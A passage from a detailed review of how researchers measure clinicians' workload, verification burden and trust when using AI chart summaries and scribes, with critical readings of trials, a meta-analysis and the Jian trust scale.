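The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an expert-reviewed entry in a university catalogue of questionnaires, reports that the original paper includes a test of validity but no measure of reliability and no check of whether the six scales belong together. Later studies have partly filled this gap. In the Chinese study, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, was a respectable 0.83. However, a high alpha doesn't prove that the scales measure workload, because six answers that all reflect a bad mood would also produce one.

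The period that people rate also matters. NASA reports two simulator studies in which participants rated their workload afterwards while watching a replay, and their ratings correlated highly with those given at the time. Surveys of clinicians rarely include a reminder like the replay. Melnick and colleagues asked physicians to think of a typical clinical day in the last week or two, and the questions in *Burnout and Cognitive Load Among Primary Care Clinicians* covered the past month.

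Long periods also include a lot of work that the tool doesn't affect. In the survey by Melnick and colleagues, differences in how usable physicians found their record software explained only about 3% of the variation in PTL. A summary tool changes a small part of that software, so a question about the whole working day could easily miss a real benefit. Researchers in a trial of Epic's chart-summary tool at the University of California, Los Angeles, addressed this problem by rewording the PTL to ask only about pre-charting, the review of a patient's record before the visit (registry entry reproduced in Syfrah, 2026).

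Rewording doesn't solve the blinding problem, and a lower score could still mean either that the tool removed work or that clinicians checked less. None of the 21 studies in Bang's review measured verification burden with a validated instrument. Researchers could get closer to measuring it by asking clinicians for one set of ratings after they read a summary and another after they check it against the notes.

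### The Paas scale and burnout questionnaires

The Paas scale, which comes from research on learning, is a single question on which people rate the mental effort they invested in a task from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high). Answering takes a few seconds, so participants can do it after every chart in a session of twenty, which would be tedious with the six scales and 15 pairwise comparisons of the NASA-TLX. However, a single rating can't show whether the effort came from the patient's complicated history, the screen layout or time pressure.

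Mental effort is also not quite the same as task demand. A doctor who gives up on an impossible chart after a minute has put in little effort, though the chart was extremely demanding. Bang accepted the Paas scale as a valid measure of workload, but none of the studies in his review used it.

Burnout questionnaires measure a lasting state, not the cognitive load of a task. The Maslach Burnout Inventory includes scales for emotional exhaustion and for depersonalization, a detached attitude towards patients. Melnick and colleagues counted physicians as having a symptom of burnout if they scored at least 27 on exhaustion or at least 10 on depersonalization. Staffing, night shifts and a difficult manager can affect these scores, and a tool that makes chart review easier may not change them for months, if at all.

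Melnick and colleagues found that physicians with a higher task load (PTL) were more likely to have symptoms of burnout. But they surveyed everyone only once, so exhaustion may have made the same work feel harder. The size of the association is also easy to misread, because they cite an earlier analysis in which a PTL 10 points lower was associated with 30% lower odds of burnout. In their own model, each additional point of PTL multiplied the odds by 1.009, so the odds were about 9% lower for a PTL 10 points lower and 30% lower for one 40 points lower. The earlier figure therefore probably refers to a 100-point scale.

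### Secondary tasks

A secondary task tests how much attention a person has to spare. While a doctor reads a chart, a tone sounds in her earphone at random moments, and she presses a pedal as fast as she can. Researchers measure her response time beforehand, when she has nothing else to do. If reading the chart uses most of her attention, she will respond more slowly or miss some tones.

Suppose a clinician takes 300 milliseconds on average to respond to a signal with no other task, 480 while reading the full chart and 390 while reading an AI summary. The chart slowed her by 180 milliseconds and the summary by 90, which suggests that the summary left her more spare attention. Unlike a rating, this result doesn't depend on her opinion of the tool.

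Suppose a doctor reads a chart and, as a side task, presses a pedal whenever a tone sounds. Her response time depends partly on which task she prioritizes. If she concentrates on the pedal and neglects the chart, she will respond quickly even if the chart is hard. Researchers therefore have to tell participants which task to prioritize and measure performance on both. The side task also adds load, and it interferes more when it uses the same sense as the main task. A tone will disturb a doctor who is listening to a patient more than one who is reading.

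Fast responses can also mean that Dr Amin skimmed the summary. Researchers can test her afterwards on the content, or plant an error for her to find, to tell whether she had attention to spare or used less of it on the patient's history. *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* (Dias, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists secondary tasks among the methods that take a lot of resources and are hard to use consistently in realistic settings. Secondary tasks suit a simulation better than a clinic, where a pedal would distract the doctor from a real patient.

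### Eyes, heart and brain

Physiological measures can track cognitive load from moment to moment without interrupting the clinician. They record bodily changes that often accompany mental effort but also have other causes.

Pupils widen slightly when a task becomes harder, and an eye tracker can record their diameter. According to *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*, this response begins 100 to 200 milliseconds after the mental work starts and fades quickly once the work ends. Emotional responses tend to last longer. Age, lack of sleep and caffeine also affect the pupil, but light is the biggest problem. *Cognition in the cockpit*, a study of pilot training, reports that light changes the pupil's diameter by several millimetres, while mental activity changes it by only 0.1 to 0.5 millimetres. If the AI summary appears on a white panel and the old notes on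 a grey one, the difference in brightness could easily affect pupil size more than the difference in load.

When researchers measure pupil size, they can match the brightness of the screens and compare each person with their own baseline. A pupil that widens from a baseline of 4.0 millimetres to 4.2 has grown by 5%. Pupils usually widen as workload rises, but in *Transforming neurophysiological data into measurable stress metric*, a study of factory workers, they became smaller as NASA-TLX scores rose.

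Clinical studies have also produced conflicting results. *Nurses' Visual Attention During Initial Observation of Patients With Suspected Pneumonia* discusses earlier work in which nursing students' pupils changed more than those of experienced nurses during tasks such as giving oxygen. Its own results seemed to contradict this. The researchers attributed the difference to the simulated case and the length of the observation. Theirs lasted 120 seconds, while the earlier one lasted ten minutes, which they considered long enough for anxiety to affect the pupils. Neither study involved decision support, so they provide little evidence about how pupils respond to an AI summary.

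The same camera records fixations (periods when the eyes rest on one spot) and the shifts of gaze between them. Long fixations often indicate that something is hard to take in. Among the factory workers, fixations generally lengthened as reported workload rose, but they also shortened over the session as the task became familiar. A clinician might also look at a line for a long time because it is important, the print is small or her mind has wandered.

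Where people look can change a lot without affecting how well they perform. *Stimulus over expertise* reports an experiment in which a video of the instructor drew learners' eyes away from the material, but they did no worse on a test of what they had learned. A clinician who often looks back and forth between a summary and its source may be checking carefully or struggling with a bad layout. Using gaze as evidence of checking raises other problems, which concern the measurement of reliance.

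Heart-rate variability (HRV) is the variation in the time between heartbeats, and it usually decreases during mental strain. A common measure is the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD). If four successive intervals last 800, 830, 810 and 850 milliseconds, the differences are 30, −20 and 40. Their squares average about 967, so the RMSSD is the square root of 967, or about 31 milliseconds. Real recordings cover several minutes of heartbeats.

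Lu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Decision-Support Interface on Mental Workload and Stress*, measured heart rate variability (HRV) in 35 emergency medical technicians in Taiwan. Each worked through simulated stroke patients for 12 minutes with the usual dispatch orders and for 12 minutes with software that ranked hospitals by the patient's chance of getting the right treatment. The order was random. RMSSD, a measure of HRV, was 28.1 milliseconds without the software and 32.4 with it, a difference of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 7.0), which suggests less strain with the software. Three of the other HRV measures did not change significantly.

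Reported workload also fell, from 62.5 to 35.5 on the NASA-TLX, and people whose RMSSD changed more tended to report a larger fall. However, the paper reports these scores inconsistently. The abstract describes them as mental demand, but the main text describes them as the total score. The text also gives the average reduction as 26.0, although the two means differ by 27.1, which is the midpoint of the reported confidence interval. The software recommended a hospital, and nobody had to read or check a summary, so the result can't be applied directly to AI-generated summaries.

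Posture, movement, breathing and stress all affect the heart. Lu and colleagues did not control for breathing, which changes when people talk. The same omission would be a serious problem in a study of ambient scribes, because a doctor who isn't typing may talk more to the patient.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* links higher workload to stronger theta waves at the front of the head and weaker alpha waves further back. According to the same review, the models researchers use to interpret the signals may need frequent recalibration. Blinking, clenching the jaw and speaking also produce electrical signals that can obscure those from the brain.

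*Neurocognitive Correlates of Clinical Decision Making* recorded EEG from eight anaesthesiology residents and eight more experienced fellows during a simulated oral exam. The fellows performed much better, but the two groups reported similar cognitive load (p = 0.84), and the strength of their brain waves did not differ significantly. The groups did differ on some measures of how closely activity in different brain areas moved together, but with 16 people and many pairs of sensors, some differences will occur by chance. The study used no decision support. EEG is probably more useful for comparing two screen designs in a laboratory than for evaluating a summary tool in a hospital.

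### What EHR logs can show

Record software logs each time a clinician opens a chart, views a note or signs a document. From these logs, researchers can calculate how long physicians spend on each patient's chart and how much they work in the evening. The data cover every clinician who uses the software, cost little to collect and don't depend on memory. The UCLA trial registered chart time per visit as an outcome separate from the PTL.

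Measuring time and cognitive load separately makes sense because the same amount of time can involve different loads. A doctor could spend six minutes in Mrs Hale's chart thinking hard about her anticoagulant or scrolling idly. Depending on how the software treats inactivity, those six minutes could also include a phone call about another patient. A busy doctor can also feel more pressure in three minutes than in ten.

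Studies have found that either time or reported load can change without a significant change in the other. In the DAX Copilot trial, only the difference in load was significant. In one study in Bang's review, radiologists took longer to read prostate scans when they used AI (23.1 minutes, up from 15.7), but their NASA-TLX scores did not change significantly. Researchers can still use logs to check whether work has moved, for example from the clinic to the evening. They can also see whether a clinician opened the source notes, which is evidence about checking more than about load.

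### When the measures disagree

Dias and colleagues tested how well HRV matches what clinicians report. They fitted 72 US Air Force clinicians with chest sensors during simulated flights with critically ill patients. Median RMSSD fell from 34.4 milliseconds at rest to 20.7 milliseconds during the simulation. Standing up could explain part of this drop, but HRV also fell between sitting at rest and sitting during a simulated take-off.

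The sensors could therefore distinguish work from rest, but they were much worse at showing who felt the most loaded. RMSSD, heart rate and a third heart measure had almost no correlation with NASA-TLX scores. After the researchers adjusted for each person's resting value, a lower RMSSD was modestly associated with a higher reported workload (standardized coefficient −0.27), but the other two measures still showed no association. An RMSSD of 25 milliseconds may be normal for one clinician and a sharp drop for another, so studies need a resting measurement from everyone.

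HRV reflects bodily strain, including fear and physical work, while the rating reflects how the person experienced and remembers the task, so the rating should not be treated as a less accurate version of HRV. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* concludes that no single measure is at once continuous, non-invasive, sensitive, specific and realistic to use at work. But researchers who collect every measure may be tempted to report whichever one improved, so they should choose a main measure that fits their question and name it in advance.

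| Question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Did preparing for a visit feel less demanding? | NASA-TLX or PTL about that task, straight afterwards | Clinicians know whether they have the tool |
| Was the change in time pressure, effort or frustration? | The separate NASA-TLX scales | Testing six scales gives chance more opportunities |
| Which of twenty charts took the most effort? | Paas scale after each chart | One number doesn't reveal the cause |
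| How much attention is left over while reading? | Secondary task in a simulation | Skimming also leaves attention to spare |
| At what moment does load rise? | Pupil size, with matched screen brightness | Light and emotion change the pupil too |
| Which part of the screen is hard to take in? | Fixations and gaze shifts | A long look may mean interest |
| Does a stressful task cause less bodily strain? | HRV compared with each person's resting value | Movement, talking and breathing affect it |
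| Do two screen designs differ in the brain activity linked to load? | EEG in a laboratory | Speech and movement disturb the signal |
| Do clinicians spend less time in the chart? | EHR logs | Less time may mean less reading |
| Are clinicians less exhausted after several months? | A burnout questionnaire | Much besides the tool affects burnout |

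## What trials have found about workload

In randomized trials, AI scribes and chart tools have made work feel moderately easier, but time savings have ranged from more than a third to almost nothing. Most of the evidence is on ambient scribes. The fullest trial of a tool that works from the chart comes from Duke University's health system.

### Duke's Scout trial

Scout, which Duke built, searches a patient's whole record and answers the user's question, linking each claim to its source. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues compared it with the EHR alone in a randomized crossover trial. Seven senior physicians from different specialties each designed a realistic task, such as preparing a case for a tumour board (a meeting of cancer specialists), and chose ten charts of patients they knew. The 20 participants, who did not know the patients, each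 completed five cases with Scout and five without, for 200 in total. Only seven participants were senior physicians; the others were trainees, nurse practitioners, physician assistants, nurses and other clinical staff.

Cases took an average of 9.67 minutes with the EHR alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, a reduction of 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31% to 44%). These averages are geometric means, which give less weight to very long cases. The times include typing the question, waiting for the answer and any checking participants did. The researchers had asked them to verify their work with Scout.

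Participants rated their workload on five of the six NASA-TLX scales, leaving out physical demand. A lower score is better on every scale, including performance.

| Scale (0 to 100) | EHR alone | Scout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 41.6 | 23.6 | −18.0 |
| Mental demand | 37.6 | 21.0 | −16.6 |
| Temporal demand | 33.4 | 22.4 | −11.0 |
| Frustration | 31.3 | 28.0 | −3.4 |
| Performance | 20.1 | 24.9 | +4.8 |
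| Raw score (average) | 32.8 | 24.1 | −8.7 |

The average fell by 8.7 points, but no single scale changed by close to that amount. Three scales fell by 11 to 18 points, frustration hardly changed, and participants thought they had performed slightly worse with Scout. An average of only mental demand, temporal demand and effort, the scales several scribe studies use, would have fallen by about 15 points and left out the worse performance ratings.

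The change in frustration could easily be due to chance, but the trial doesn't show that frustration stayed the same, because the confidence interval runs from a fall of 8.4 points to a rise of 1.7. Gao and colleagues suggest that verifying the answers and adjusting to a new way of working may have offset the relief of searching less.

The performance ratings are more surprising, because the graders did not score the work lower when Scout was used. The physician who designed each task scored the work from 0 to 10 without knowing who had done it or whether they had used Scout. Gao and colleagues had decided in advance to call Scout non-inferior if the confidence interval ruled out a drop of more than half a point. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout (−0.20 to 0.61) and relevance was 0.05 points higher (−0.33 to 0.43), so both met that criterion. Completeness was 0.84 points higher (0.44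 to 1.24), which suggests a real improvement.

Gao and colleagues think people who find facts in a chart themselves may feel surer of them than people who review an AI answer. They also point out that participants' only training was a video and a 30-minute meeting. If the first explanation is right, the lower ratings could be useful, since a clinician who feels unsure has a reason to check. But participants who felt they had done better with Scout and read the performance scale backwards would also have made performance with Scout look worse. The low averages suggest that most people read the scale correctly, though a few mistakes could account for part of a five-point difference.

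The good quality scores don't show that participants checked carefully, because someone who copied Scout's answers without opening a source would probably have scored well too. The researchers checked all 187 claims in Scout's answers for five patients by hand and found only six that lacked proper support. Two of the six were correct but had no adequate citation, and some of the other four relied on outdated notes. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show how many the participants would have caught.

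Duke was also evaluating its own product, and participants knew when they were using it. In a pilot outside the trial, 213 people asked Scout 6,641 questions in just over three months, and 54% of the questions were requests for broad chart review or summaries. The pilot showed some demand, but many of those who tried Scout didn't become weekly users. By the end, about 70 people were using it each week.

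### Randomized trials of ambient scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* reports a trial that gave 238 physicians either DAX Copilot, Nabla or no scribe. The main outcome was the time physicians spent on each note. Compared with the control group, this time fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX (95% confidence interval from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise).

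The PTL score, a measure of reported workload out of 400, was 39.9 points lower with DAX (7.9 to 71.9 lower) and 31.7 points lower with Nabla (from 63.8 lower to 0.4 higher). DAX had the larger estimated reduction in workload and Nabla the larger estimated time saving, but the intervals overlap so much that the trial provides little evidence of any difference between the products.

On a 100-point scale, DAX reduced workload by about 10 points and Nabla by 8, similar to Scout's 8.7. This may be a coincidence, because Scout's participants rated single tasks and the questionnaires used different scales. Physicians also used DAX in only 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. If DAX's entire effect came from those visits and physicians' ratings reflected a simple average of all their visits, the reduction would be about 30 points (10 / 0.335) per visit with the scribe. Both assumptions are uncertain,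 since physicians probably chose visits where they expected the scribe to help. Still, low use could explain some of the gap between this trial and studies that report much larger effects.

On a five-point scale, the physicians still reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" with both products, and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. They describe the workload and burnout results as secondary findings that larger trials need to confirm.

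Afshar and Baumann's trial at UW Health, in which 66 clinicians started using a scribe in three waves, is better evidence about burnout than about cognitive load. Its two main outcomes were professional fulfilment and a burnout score that combined work exhaustion with disengagement from other people. Task load was one of ten secondary outcomes. Testing two main outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, so the researchers used a threshold of 2.5% for each instead of the usual 5%.

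Bang reports that the burnout score fell by 0.44 points (0.25 to 0.62) on a scale from 1 to 5. Professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to the clinical news site Consultant360. Yet the share of clinicians above the cutoff for high fulfilment rose from 25.8% to 41.5%. A small average change can move many people across a cutoff if they start close to it. Unlike the main analysis, these raw shares also don't account for other changes over time.

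Time spent on notes fell by 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes, per eight-hour day. Work outside working hours fell by 0.19 hours, but the interval around that estimate reached zero. Both figures exclude extreme values that arose when the researchers scaled everyone's time to an eight-hour day. For example, if a clinician logs one hour of work and spends half of it on notes, scaling turns those 30 minutes into four hours. The result for work outside hours is much less secure than the result for notes because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the top 3% of observations.

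Clinicians in the UW Health trial used the scribe for a median of 71% of their notes, more than twice the rate in the DAX and Nabla trial. This might be why the benefits were clearer, although all the UW Health participants had also said they were willing to use a scribe.

### Why work can feel easier without taking much less time

Clinicians tend to believe that AI scribes save more time than the logs show. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, the logs showed that frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. In the survey, most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic. The comparison is imperfect because the survey included everyone, while the log analysis included only frequent users. Burnout did not change significantly.

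Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a much larger comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at the same institutions. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers, doubts that these modest time savings fully explain the changes in burnout seen with scribes.

One possible explanation is that with a scribe, the doctor no longer has to type while listening, which would lower her cognitive load during the visit even if she spent just as long on the note. Interviews after the UW Health trial fit this explanation. Ten clinicians described less mental strain and more attention to the patient, and patients also said their clinicians seemed more attentive. The patients' accounts are valuable because patients were not rating their own workload. But only 20 of the 856 people invited took part, and those who noticed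 a difference may have been more eager to talk about it.

Workload findings also depend on what the software is compared with. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a program in two emergency departments where human scribes cut documentation time by 36%. A hospital that replaces scribes with software might save money without making its doctors' work easier.

Some randomized trials don't compare scribes with ordinary documentation. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* lists a crossover trial of two scribes, in which researchers randomized 160 clinicians and analysed 136. Burnout fell from its starting level with both scribes. Randomization made the comparison between the two products fair, but the fall in burnout is still before-and-after evidence.

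### What the 2026 meta-analysis adds

A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies to estimate an average effect. The review by Bang covers 21 studies with 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. Thirteen studies tested ambient scribes, and none tested a chart-summary tool like the one Dr Amin used. Bang pooled only six outcomes, each from two or three studies:

| Outcome | Studies | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
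|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2 | −1.29 SD (−3.64 to 1.07) | Very low |
| Temporal demand | 2 | −1.46 SD (−2.81 to −0.11) | Low |
| Effort | 2 | −1.29 SD (−2.16 to −0.42) | Moderate |
| Documentation time | 2 | −0.24 SD (−1.10 to 0.61) | Low |
| Work exhaustion | 3 | −0.35 points (−0.58 to −0.12) | Low |
| Burnout | 3 | odds ratio 0.47 (0.25 to 0.86) | Low |

"SD" means standard deviations, and an odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of burnout. The certainty ratings follow GRADE, a widely used system in which reviewers lower the rating for problems such as biased study designs, conflicting results and imprecise estimates.

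The intervals are wide because Bang used a cautious method for small numbers of studies. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With only two studies, Bang's method extends the interval 12.71 standard errors on either side, making it about 6.5 times as wide. For effort, the ordinary interval would have been −1.42 to −1.16, which is misleadingly precise for two studies.

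Bang also calculated prediction intervals for outcomes with three studies. These estimate where the true effect might lie in a new setting, such as another hospital, whereas confidence intervals show how uncertain the average effect is. The prediction interval for work exhaustion runs from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33. For burnout, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.06 to 3.82.

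These ranges sound as if scribes help in some hospitals and do harm in others, but the studies provide no evidence of that. Bang estimated no variation between the three studies of work exhaustion beyond what chance would produce. The standard error was about 0.054 points, and with three studies the prediction interval extends 12.71 standard errors either way:

−0.35 ± 12.71 × 0.054 = −1.04 to 0.34

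This almost exactly reproduces the published interval. The interval is therefore wide because there are only three studies, too few to show much about how the effect varies from place to place.

A bigger problem is that all three pooled workload estimates combine the same two uncontrolled before-and-after studies. One is the survey of volunteers in six US health systems. The other followed 100 clinicians at Sutter Health, an investor in the scribe's maker, and had a 57% survey response rate. The estimates include neither of the randomized scribe trials.

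The pooled estimate for work exhaustion includes the two trials, but its third study tested GPT-4 drafts of replies to patients' messages. Bang states that every pooled result came from ambient documentation, yet elsewhere classifies the GPT-4 tool separately.

Bang gives the effect of scribes on workload an overall rating of "moderate", although only one of the three pooled workload scales received that rating. To support the rating, he states that 13 studies consistently found NASA-TLX reductions of "24-40 points". This cannot be correct, because he lists only nine of the 13 studies as using the NASA-TLX or a version of it.

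The range also appears to repeat Bang's confusion of the PTL's 400-point scale with a 100-point one. The lower figure matches the 24.4-point drop in an uncontrolled study of 48 physicians using DAX Copilot. The upper figure matches the randomized DAX trial, but that trial's result was equivalent to about 10 points out of 100, well below the claimed range. Bang also gives p < 0.01 for the workload results of both scribes in that trial, but Nabla's confidence interval includes zero.

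There is another error in the reported results of the crossover in which 40 clinicians each compared two clinic sessions. Bang gives the reduction in workload as 60.7% in the table and 46.6% in the text. The second figure is correct, since scores fell from 221.2 to 118.2. That is still a large effect, and unlike in the DAX trial, clinicians were asked about sessions in which they had definitely used the scribe.

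Scribes probably reduce the workload that willing clinicians report, but the average size of the effect is uncertain, and the review's pooled figures aren't much more informative than the individual trials. The review's summary suggests a broader conclusion than this evidence supports.

### Tools that added work

Two studies in the same review show that AI can also make work slower or harder. One is the study of prostate scans, in which a German radiology department used software that marks suspicious areas on MRI scans. Reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, without a significant change in reported workload. Bang lists this as the overall change in his table but attributes the extra time to complex cases in his text, so it's unclear how widely the slowdown applied. He also reports that diagnostic performance improved, so the extra time may have been worthwhile.

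The second tool was an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a paediatric emergency department. Among 40 clinicians and nurses, the average NASA-TLX score rose from 43 to 57. Bang links the rise to verification burden and alert fatigue, in which frequent alerts wear people down and they start to ignore them. That is plausible, but the study had no validated measure of verification burden. It also had no control group, so a busier season or sicker children could have raised the scores too.

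Both tools added a task without removing the original one. A radiologist still has to read the whole scan, and now also has to judge each mark. A scribe instead takes over a task the doctor would otherwise do. This difference probably explains part of the contrast, but decision support doesn't always add work. In a simulation with 44 physicians and nurses, software that guided decisions about massive blood transfusion lowered workload to 57.1, from 64.5 with paper guidance. The software may have helped because it replaced the paper guidance.

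A chart summary removes a task if Dr Amin reads it instead of Mrs Hale's notes, but adds one if she reads the notes as well.

### Verification burden

Whether a summary saves time depends on how much of it the clinician checks and how long each check takes. Suppose Mrs Hale's summary contains 12 claims and takes one minute to read. If Dr Amin needs 30 seconds to find the source of each claim, reading the summary and checking every claim takes seven minutes, as long as she would have needed for the chart. If she checks only the four claims about medicines, she spends three minutes. Links to the sources, like those in Scout, could cut each check to ten seconds, so that reading the summary and checking all 12 claims would also take three minutes. Even if she checks every claim, she may still miss information that the summary omits.

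*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface designed to make reports drafted by a language model quick to check. The reports described how well patients were following their treatment, and the screen showed each section beside a chart of the relevant data. Physicians normally needed at least 15 minutes to write such a report, and the designers hoped to reduce this to about five.

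Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and changed only about 8% of the content, but did not report saving time. The researchers call this an accountability paradox. Physicians remain responsible for the report, so they have to verify all of it, however accurate the draft is.

Zhang and colleagues provide only thin evidence on workload, because they relied on physicians' ratings and did not time anyone. After each case, physicians rated the time and effort saved from 1 to 10, where 5 meant the same as writing the report by hand. The average was 4.79, but it depends heavily on who took part, since there were only three physicians and their individual averages were 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38. The physicians did not write any of the same reports by hand for comparison, and nobody recorded which parts they verified. They may have checked everything out of a sense of responsibility, or picked the middle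 of the scale because they noticed no difference. Most cases were also urgent, which would encourage more careful checking than a routine report.

The study suggests that the amount of editing is a poor measure of verification burden. A physician may read a paragraph, compare it with three graphs and change nothing, so the final text shows no trace of the checking.

Dartmouth's news release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* claims that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than they would spend writing their own. The underlying study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), estimated the edits by having a language model compare AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. It did not observe any physicians editing drafts.

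For each sentence in the clinician's reply, the model looked for matching content in the draft. Content missing from the draft counted as an expected addition, and unmatched content in the draft counted as an expected deletion. The model agreed with human experts on 96% of these judgements. In one test with 300 real messages, drafts from three small language models with no special training covered an average of 26% of what the clinicians had written. Only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies, so the other 93% counted as expected deletions.

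Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two percentages into a single score of about 0.10, which they interpret as the expected reduction in editing work. The score treats additions and deletions as equal work, although composing a question for the patient takes more time and thought than deleting a paragraph. It also assumes that clinicians would edit the draft until it matched the reply they would have written themselves, when a busy clinician might accept a different reply that was good enough. The clinicians in this test were paid to write ideal replies without the usual time pressure, so the estimate probably overstates how much editing clinicians would do in practice.

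In the comparison, the AI drafts were particularly poor at asking patients for more information. The news release gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A clinician who only polished the wording of that draft would have made few edits and missed the most important problem.

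The Dartmouth team acknowledges that it has yet to measure actual editing time. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, reports that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, and he guesses that drafts become clearly worthwhile when physicians edit less than 30% of them. Physicians in Zhang's study edited far less than that and still reported no saving, though they worked with longer reports, mostly on urgent cases.

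Results were more favourable among physicians who used AI drafts for their own messages. In the GPT-4 study of 162 physicians that Bang included, task load fell from 61.3 to 47.3 over five weeks. However, adoption was only about 20%, there was no control group, and 30% of participants didn't answer the follow-up survey. Task load may have fallen because it was easier to start from even an imperfect draft, or the drop may reflect that physicians who found the drafts annoying were less likely to answer the survey.

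### The UCLA trial of chart summaries

The trial of Epic's chart-summary tool at the University of California, Los Angeles, should provide more direct evidence on the kind of tool Dr Amin used. Researchers planned to randomize 284 outpatient clinicians to the tool or usual care for 90 days, according to the trial's registry entry, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*. The entry lists the trial as in progress and closed to new participants.

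The main outcome is the PTL score. The researchers also plan to examine time spent in the record, burnout, usability and patients' experience. They randomized clinicians who already had an AI scribe separately from those who did not, because a scribe could lower the workload in either trial group and make the effect of the summaries harder to detect. They also balanced the groups on initial workload and chart-review time.

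The trial has 284 participants, many more than Scout's, and takes place during ordinary clinics, where clinicians can decide how much to check. But they will know whether they have the tool, and none of the outcomes in the registry entry measures missed errors. So if workload and chart time both fall, it could be because clinicians checked less.

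## Measuring trust and reliance

To find out why effort falls when clinicians use AI summaries, researchers need to know how much clinicians rely on the text and whether it deserves that reliance. The easiest way to measure reliance is to ask, but people's answers are only a rough guide to their behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system tended to follow its recommendations more often. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.43), so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the advice.

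Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, explains how people's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. They treat trust as an attitude. People's beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes what they intend to do, and the intention leads to an action. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can also affect the action. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate.

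General attitudes to technology can be even more misleading. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to complacency detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7%. Choosing the most sceptical clinicians to review AI drafts might therefore not provide the most careful reviewers.

### Calibrated trust

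According to Lee and See, trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. In their example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

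A person's overall level of trust can be about right but still be a poor guide in a particular case. Lee and See therefore add two more properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If an update halves the number of errors in the summaries and Dr Amin's trust hardly changes, its resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. Dr Amin would show functional specificity if she trusted the tool's list of diagnoses more than its list of medicines. She would show temporal specificity if she trusted the tool less for a patient who had just left hospital, because the latest notes might not be in the record yet.

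Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that support trust: how well the system has performed, how it works and what it was designed to do. Dr Amin has seen two hundred sound summaries, so she has plenty of information about the tool's performance. She would need information about how it works to know that it never reads nurses' phone notes, since the good summaries might not reveal that limit.

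A trust rating alone cannot show whether a clinician's trust is well calibrated, because 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular error rate. Researchers can test whether ratings rise and fall with the quality of the tool. They can also ask clinicians to estimate how many of 100 summaries contain a wrong or missing medicine, and compare the estimate with an audit. If a clinician estimates 2 and the audit finds 8, the clinician overtrusts the tool to report medicines correctly.

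### The Jian trust scale

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from a US Air Force project. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how it was developed, and a journal version followed in 2000. The researchers wanted to base the questions on people's understanding of trust, because earlier questionnaires had started from researchers' theories.

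Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped Jian and colleagues choose 96 words related to trust. Then 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, either in general, between people or towards automated systems. Next, 30 people rated how similar the words were in each of the 435 possible pairs of 30 of the words. Jian and colleagues then grouped similar words and wrote one statement for each of 12 groups.

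Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements are negative:

- the system is deceptive
- it behaves in an underhanded manner
- I am suspicious of its intent, action or outputs
- I am wary of it
- its actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome

The other seven items are positive. Respondents rate how confident they are in the system, whether it provides security, has integrity, is dependable and is reliable, whether they can trust it, and how familiar they are with it.

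To get a single score, researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements by subtracting each from 8, then average all 12 ratings. Suppose Dr Amin rates the negative statements 2, 1, 4, 5 and 3, and the positive ones 5, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. Her negative ratings become 6, 7, 4, 3 and 5. Her total is 25 + 34 = 59, and her score is 59 / 12 = 4.9.

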